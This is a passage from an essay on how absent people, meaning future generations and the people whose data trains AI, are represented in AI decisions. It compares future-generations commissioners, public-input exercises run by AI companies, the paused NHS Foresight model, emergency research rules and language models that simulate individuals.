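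About 130 million people are born each year, so in a little over 60 years there will have been as many births as there are people alive today. A trustee who cast one vote for each person to be born over a longer period than that would outvote everyone now alive.

Defenders of trusteeship can fairly reply that politicians also claim to know what "the public" wants, and that the unborn are part of the dispute whether or not they have an advocate. If they have none, living people settle it without hearing from anyone whose job is to disagree. That justifies giving a trustee the right to speak, see documents and get a reasoned answer, but not a veto. As with the strangers in the photographs, two advocates with opposing positions would be better than one.

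### Offices in Israel, Wales and Finland

Several countries have tried to represent future generations in government. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and put a former judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. He could demand information from public bodies and give opinions on bills that would affect later generations. He could also ask for time to prepare an opinion, which let him delay legislation that ministers wanted to pass quickly.

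When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and in 2010 it abolished the office. Members complained about its cost and its interference in their work. The commission's power to cause delay was probably both its most useful feature and the main reason it did not last. It closed long before today's AI systems existed, so it has no record on them.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law passed the year before. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how well they consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and make recommendations. A body that receives a recommendation must follow it or publish a good reason for not doing so. The commissioner cannot block a decision or fine anyone.

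In the office's best-known intervention, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway around Newport. The Welsh government cancelled the road in 2019, but the first minister cited its cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to know how much Howe influenced the decision. Residents have had less success using the law themselves. When they relied on it to fight a school closure, a High Court judge refused permission for the challenge, ruling that the law's duties were too general to enforce in that way.

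The office's work on AI has mostly concerned jobs and schools. A 2019 paper it published with the economist Calvin Jones argued that Welsh education should prepare children for an automated economy. Its first two formal reviews concerned public purchasing and the Welsh government's own working methods. The first matters for AI because a hospital or council that buys an AI system must consider its long-term effects. But the law does not bind private developers. It also does not cover the police, who answer to the UK government, even though South Wales Police was among the first British forces to use live face recognition.

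Finland gives the job to members of parliament. Its Committee for the Future, which dates from 1993, studies long-term questions and new technology, and prepares parliament's response to the government's report on the future. In 2021 it questioned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, about topics including poverty and unemployment, though this was mostly a demonstration. More importantly, the committee's members are elected, which gives them a mandate that Shoham and Howe lacked. But that mandate comes from living voters, so it brings back the bias that Thompson described.

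### The UN Declaration on Future Generations

In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of the Pact for the Future. It defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, which excludes the living teenagers whom the German judges protected. Governments promised to consider future generations when making policy, using methods such as long-term forecasts and impact assessments. The declaration is not legally binding and gives nobody the right to sue.

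Its follow-up consists mostly of reporting. Governments noted the Secretary-General's plan to appoint a special envoy for future generations, and agreed to review progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028. They made more specific promises about AI in another part of the pact, the Global Digital Compact, and these led the General Assembly to set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel's task is to summarise evidence, not to represent anyone.

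An envoy could still be useful in the way Rubenstein describes, by proposing standards and publicising failures to meet them. For example, an envoy could ask the developer of the photograph model how often the model misidentifies children and how a later government could withdraw it. The developer would have to answer only if a national law required it.

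## Standing in for absent people inside AI development

Commissioners for future generations comment from outside, often after plans are well advanced. Many decisions about AI that affect absent people happen earlier and without a judge, when a company writes the rules its chatbot will follow or a health service lets researchers train a model on medical records. Developers and public bodies have tried to represent absent people in these decisions by questioning a sample of the public and by asking a committee to approve the use of data. Researchers are also testing whether a language model can predict what absent people would have said.

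Four questions help in judging each method. Did the people affected hear about the decision? Could they refuse? Did whoever spoke for them have a conflict of interest? Could anyone overturn the result?

### Asking a thousand people how a chatbot should behave

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write one. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that they asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and tried to make the group match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform that finds groups of people who vote alike, to vote on proposed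 rules and add their own. They suggested 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers kept rules that had support across the opinion groups. One group wanted the AI to put the common good above individual rights and another wanted the opposite, so the organisers included neither rule. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written.

The company then trained an experimental model on the public's version. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question in positive terms where the baseline refused to answer. Anthropic still decided what went into its products. In 2024, it added one principle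 from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a narrower first exercise, a pilot run with the same non-profit in June 2023 to rank the AI risks that most worried the American public. OpenAI's main exercise came two years later and concerned the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English.

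The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. But OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so it might have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than because of the Spec.

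Researchers and a second AI system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. In an internal review, OpenAI accepted some and postponed others. Many participants wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults, for example, but OpenAI said this needed more research and product work. It also declined to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of mass manipulation. Nobody showed the final amendments to the participants to check that they matched what people had meant.

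Some other exercises gave people more time to think. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts before giving their views on chatbots. Several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, later backed a similar forum on AI agents. In December 2025 Anthropic instead sought a larger sample, using an AI interviewer to question roughly 81,000 Claude users. All of them were customers who had accepted an invitation, so the results provide little evidence of what people who have never used Claude think.

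These exercises mostly concerned how an AI system should behave. Neither Anthropic's constitution project nor OpenAI's survey asked participants whether the company should have trained on their writing.

### What a random sample can and cannot do

A random sample has a major advantage over a public announcement because the organisers contact the people they want to hear from. Someone who has never thought about training data is as likely to be picked as a campaigner. The organisers can then explain the plan, answer questions and find out what uninformed people would say if they were informed.

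The explanation people are given can change their answer. The National Data Guardian, who advises the English health service on patient data, reports mixed views among people new to the subject. But participants in public discussions who had time and information recognised that the health service needs comprehensive data, according to the Guardian's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025). Campaigners could fairly ask who wrote the information these participants received.

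In the photograph case, suppose the developer could survey 1,000 people chosen at random from the 100 million in its dataset, and 700 said they would accept the training. The share of the whole group who would accept it would probably be within three percentage points of 70 percent. This would be much better evidence than silence, and it would help a European regulator decide whether the training matched people's reasonable expectations. It might also persuade a hesitant developer to go ahead.

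If 700 of the 1,000 people sampled agreed to the plan, some 30 million of the people the sample represents would still refuse. The developer couldn't leave them out, because the sample doesn't identify them. Nobody chose the 700 to give permission for others, just as people who answer an opinion poll don't vote for their neighbours. The survey would be more useful if 700 people objected, because the developer could no longer claim that people's silence meant they accepted the plan, and stopping would not harm anyone's rights.

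A random sample can easily miss small groups with a lot to lose. Perhaps 10,000 people in the photographs are hiding from a violent former partner. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of including none of them. A separate sample of people in that position would fix this, but only if somebody thinks to create one. The developer also could not draw the main sample from its dataset, because it cannot contact 80 million of the people in it. It would have to survey the general public and ask them to imagine that they were in the photographs.

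### Foresight and the records of 57 million patients

A committee can permit something without knowing what the public thinks. The clearest AI example is Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on the records of about 57 million people in England. It predicts the next event in a person's medical history from earlier ones. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the training data at more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including diagnoses, hospital admissions and vaccinations.

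There is good reason to want everyone's records, because a model trained on volunteers may work badly for minorities and for people with rare diseases, who are hard to find in smaller datasets. The researchers worked inside a secure system run by NHS England, the body in charge of the health service, and neither the data nor the model could leave it. Names, addresses and dates of birth had been removed.

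That does not make people anonymous. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint from a patient privacy group, gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The combination of the three birth dates is almost certainly unique to her, so someone who knows the dates could use them to find the rest of her record. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, told journalists that nobody could be completely certain that a person "couldn't be spotted in that dataset", according to ZME Science.

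Family doctors supplied some of the data for research on Covid-19. A 2020 agreement let a group of universities use it under a programme led by the charity Health Data Research UK. A minister, Merron (2025), in *NHS*, told Parliament that an independent group advising on data releases had reviewed this agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022, and that a panel representing doctors had advised on it twice. Individual projects then needed approval from the programme's own oversight board, where NHS England's representative could block them.

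Members of the public helped to approve Foresight too. One of them, quoted anonymously in the British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, welcomed the project's "focus on transparency". But almost none of the patients knew about it, as with the London hospital that gave its records to DeepMind. Most could have learned of it only from publicity in May 2025, when training was under way.

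Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it, too, had been unaware that anyone was training an AI model on the Covid data. The committee asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the data protection regulator. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that NHS England replied that the doctors' panel had reviewed the agreement. NHS England still agreed to pause the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer investigated.

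Both sides could be telling the truth, because the doctors' panel last advised on the agreement in July 2021 and medConfidential dates the start of Foresight to 2023. The panel had approved an arrangement for urgent pandemic research, and the programme's own board later decided that this covered a general model of people's medical futures. A committee's permission can widen in this way, especially when the body that wants the data also interprets the permission.

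NHS England then ended the separate approval route and sent the programme's pending projects to its independent advisory group. According to medConfidential's reading of the minutes, the group at first declined to support most of them, although the programme's board had approved them all.

Patients had only a partial right to refuse. Those who had told their family doctor not to share their records were left out, but ZME Science reports that this refusal did not cover data from hospitals and vaccination programmes. More than three million people have registered a wider objection, the National Data Opt-out, but pandemic research was exempt from it. The National Data Guardian warns that, because of its exemptions, the opt-out "no longer reflects what many believe it offers". Leaving out the people who had registered it would have removed roughly 5 percent of the records. That would be a real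 loss if they differ from other patients, but the researchers would still have had data on more than 50 million people.

Foresight was still paused when *The Adolescent Health Study*, by medConfidential, discussed it in 2026. In August, Foresight's researchers published a paper about the model saying they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure system before they lost access. According to medConfidential, the regulator accepted that the project concerned Covid and that NHS England was responsible for the data. The group also says the researchers have never submitted Foresight to the independent advisory group, which would be the obvious way to restart it. Its account should be read with some caution, because medConfidential is a party to the dispute and has nothing good to say about the researchers.

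The government has since opened the doctors' pandemic data to a different kind of research, approved studies whose participants have agreed to take part (NHS England, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, 2026). This respects people's choices, but those who volunteer can differ from those who don't. The roughly 500,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, the best-known study of this kind, are healthier than the average person.

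### Emergency research without consent

American medicine has a stricter procedure for people who cannot be asked. A patient whose heart has stopped cannot agree to join a trial of a new drug, and there may be no time to find a relative. Since 1996, a Food and Drug Administration rule has let researchers enrol such patients without consent, but only if the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the patient stands to benefit directly, and the research could not practicably be done any other way.

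The researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will take place and where its patients will come from. They have to announce the plan, its risks and its expected benefits before they start, and publish the results afterwards. An ethics board has to approve the trial, and an independent committee monitors the data during the trial. Somebody must tell the patient or a relative about the trial as soon as possible, and that person can end the patient's participation without penalty.

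Researchers can consult a community without getting its consent. They may hold public meetings or conduct telephone surveys, and the ethics board considers what people said, but the community does not vote. In the trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute that ambulance crews gave to badly injured patients starting in 2004, people who objected could ask for a blue bracelet. They had to know about the trial beforehand and be wearing the bracelet when they were injured. Of the patients assigned to PolyHeme, 13.4 percent died within 30 days, compared with 9.6 percent of those who got standard care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the product never reached the market.

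Critics' main objection was that patients could keep receiving PolyHeme in hospital for up to 12 hours, even though real blood was available there. Public meetings did not prevent this, and probably not many of those attending understood that part of the design.

Foresight would have failed several of these conditions. Its patients were not unconscious, and many use the NHS app, which could have been used to notify them. Sending 57 million letters at 50 pence each would have cost £28.5 million, a lot for a research project but not impossible. Patients also did not stand to gain directly from having their records in the training set. But training a model in a locked system carries none of the physical risk of an untested blood substitute, so demanding every safeguard would be excessive. Announcing the project beforehand and letting people withdraw until training began would have cost little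 by comparison.

The National Data Guardian's research suggests that such an announcement can work. Her office and two health service programmes wrote explanations of how the service uses patient data and tested them on members of the public. Most participants understood the explanations and found the safeguards reassuring. But participants were given the material, whereas a notice on a website reaches only people who look for it.

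### Language models as representatives

Consulting people is slow, and those not yet born can't be consulted at all, so some researchers have tried using a language model as the representative. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to stand in for particular people while a group tried to agree on a statement. They judged a representative by whether the group reached the same result as it would have with the person present. They found the approach feasible, using examples of what people had written in earlier discussions.

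The most encouraging results come from models that know a lot about the individual. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a standard social survey as that person. The model matched the person's real answers about 69 percent of the time. People matched their own answers only about 81 percent of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model was roughly 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

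The interviews also narrowed the accuracy gap between the political groups the model predicted best and worst, from about 12 percentage points when the model had only demographic details to about 8.

Tianyi Peng and colleagues got much weaker results in 2025. They built "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel from each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the two averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The twins' answers varied less than the people's and were most accurate for participants who were better educated, richer and politically moderate.

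Both methods need the person's cooperation, which is a serious problem when representing someone who cannot be found. Without an interview or a long questionnaire, the model has to work from a description such as "a 60-year-old disabled woman in Ohio". A 2025 study by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers often resembled what outsiders imagine a group thinks more than what its members said, and they made the members sound too much alike.

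These errors would matter in the photograph case, where some of the strangers in the background would happily accept the training and others would be terrified by it. If a model gives the same mildly worried answer for all of them, its answers won't show who most needs an advocate.

People not yet born are even harder to stand in for, because there are no real answers to compare with the model's. A chatbot told to speak as a woman living in 2080 will answer fluently, but it has learned only from past and present people, so it can only extend their opinions. A partial test would be to train a model on nothing written after 1913, ask it to speak for people in 1980 and compare its answers with surveys from that year. Researchers in Zurich announced models with similarly early cut-off dates in late 2025. Even if such a model's answers matched the surveys, that would not prove that a current model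 can speak accurately for people in 2080.

The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it may have trained the representative and can reword its instructions until the answer is convenient. A human guardian who disagrees can at least complain to a judge. Developers can make better use of a simulated representative by having it look for objections that nobody has raised, which they can then put to real people. Generating 500 simulated complaints costs very little, and one of them might mention the violent former partner.

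### The four questions compared

The table applies the four questions to the main examples. It treats the simulated representative as one that a developer runs for itself.

| | Did those affected hear of it? | Could they refuse? | Did their advocate have conflicts? | Could anyone overturn the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | About 1,000 did beforehand | No | OpenAI chose the prompts and interpreted the answers | Only OpenAI |
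| Foresight's approval | Hardly any before training began | Partly, for family doctors' records | The board belonged to the programme that wanted the data | NHS England, which paused it after doctors objected |
| US emergency research | Some beforehand, and patients or relatives afterwards | Sometimes in advance, and always once they could be asked | Researchers ran the consultation, but others reviewed and monitored the trial | The ethics board or the regulator, and patients for themselves |
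| Simulated representative | No | No | The developer built and instructed it | Only the developer |

Emergency research does best because it has several protections. If the public meetings fail, the ethics board may still reject the study, and if the board makes a mistake, the monitoring committee may notice that patients are dying. Someone also has to face the patient or the family afterwards and explain what was done, which nobody has to do after a survey or a simulation.

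Foresight is the only AI project in the table that outsiders managed to stop. Family doctors had no vote on its oversight board, but they are legally responsible for their patients' records (RCGP, 2025). This was more useful than a vote because it made them hard for NHS England to ignore. They also had their own reason to object, since patients who distrust the system may stop telling their doctors things. Doctors are not perfect representatives, and one commenter on Pulse's article accused them of protecting a monopoly. But the strangers in the photographs would be better off if whoever held their pictures had a similar legal duty and as strong a reason to act on it.

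### Why developers keep the final word

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small number of developers set the values of AI systems and that the public has had little say in them. None of the companies has responded by promising to do whatever a sample of the public prefers. OpenAI, which explains its reasons most fully, says its participants compared answers to particular prompts without weighing principles against each other or considering wider effects, such as those on children's safety or large-scale voter manipulation. Some proposed changes might not work in practice, because a model can't always tell what a user intends. The sample was also small and favoured people who read English.

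Those are sound reasons not to treat a thousand rankings of chatbot answers as binding. A company also remains legally responsible for its product and could hardly defend itself in court by saying it had followed the survey.

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, arranged forms of participation on a ladder according to how much power they gave citizens. She classed consultation as tokenism, because people may be heard without any assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Most of the exercises at AI companies belong in that category, since the company picks the topic, recruits the participants, interprets what they said and decides whether to act on it. OpenAI could also repair most of the defects it cites, for example by showing people the trade-offs and recruiting in more languages. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way "to help keep humanity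 in control of how AI is used", which is a large claim when the company is free to set that feedback aside.

OpenAI published its data and explained why it rejected some proposals, which is more than most companies do. A stronger process would commit the company in advance to follow the sample's answers on a few specified questions, or to publish its reasons for not doing so and let an independent body judge them. The questions would have to include some the company would rather not ask, such as whether to delete the strangers' photographs.

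Even then, the sample's authority would depend on the people it stands in for. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. Its members had heard from experts and campaigners over several months, and 64 percent of those voting favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. The constitution changed only after Parliament called a referendum and about 66 percent of voters agreed, in May 2018, to remove the ban. The electorate could have overruled the assembly, but nobody has yet organised a comparable vote of all the people in a training set.
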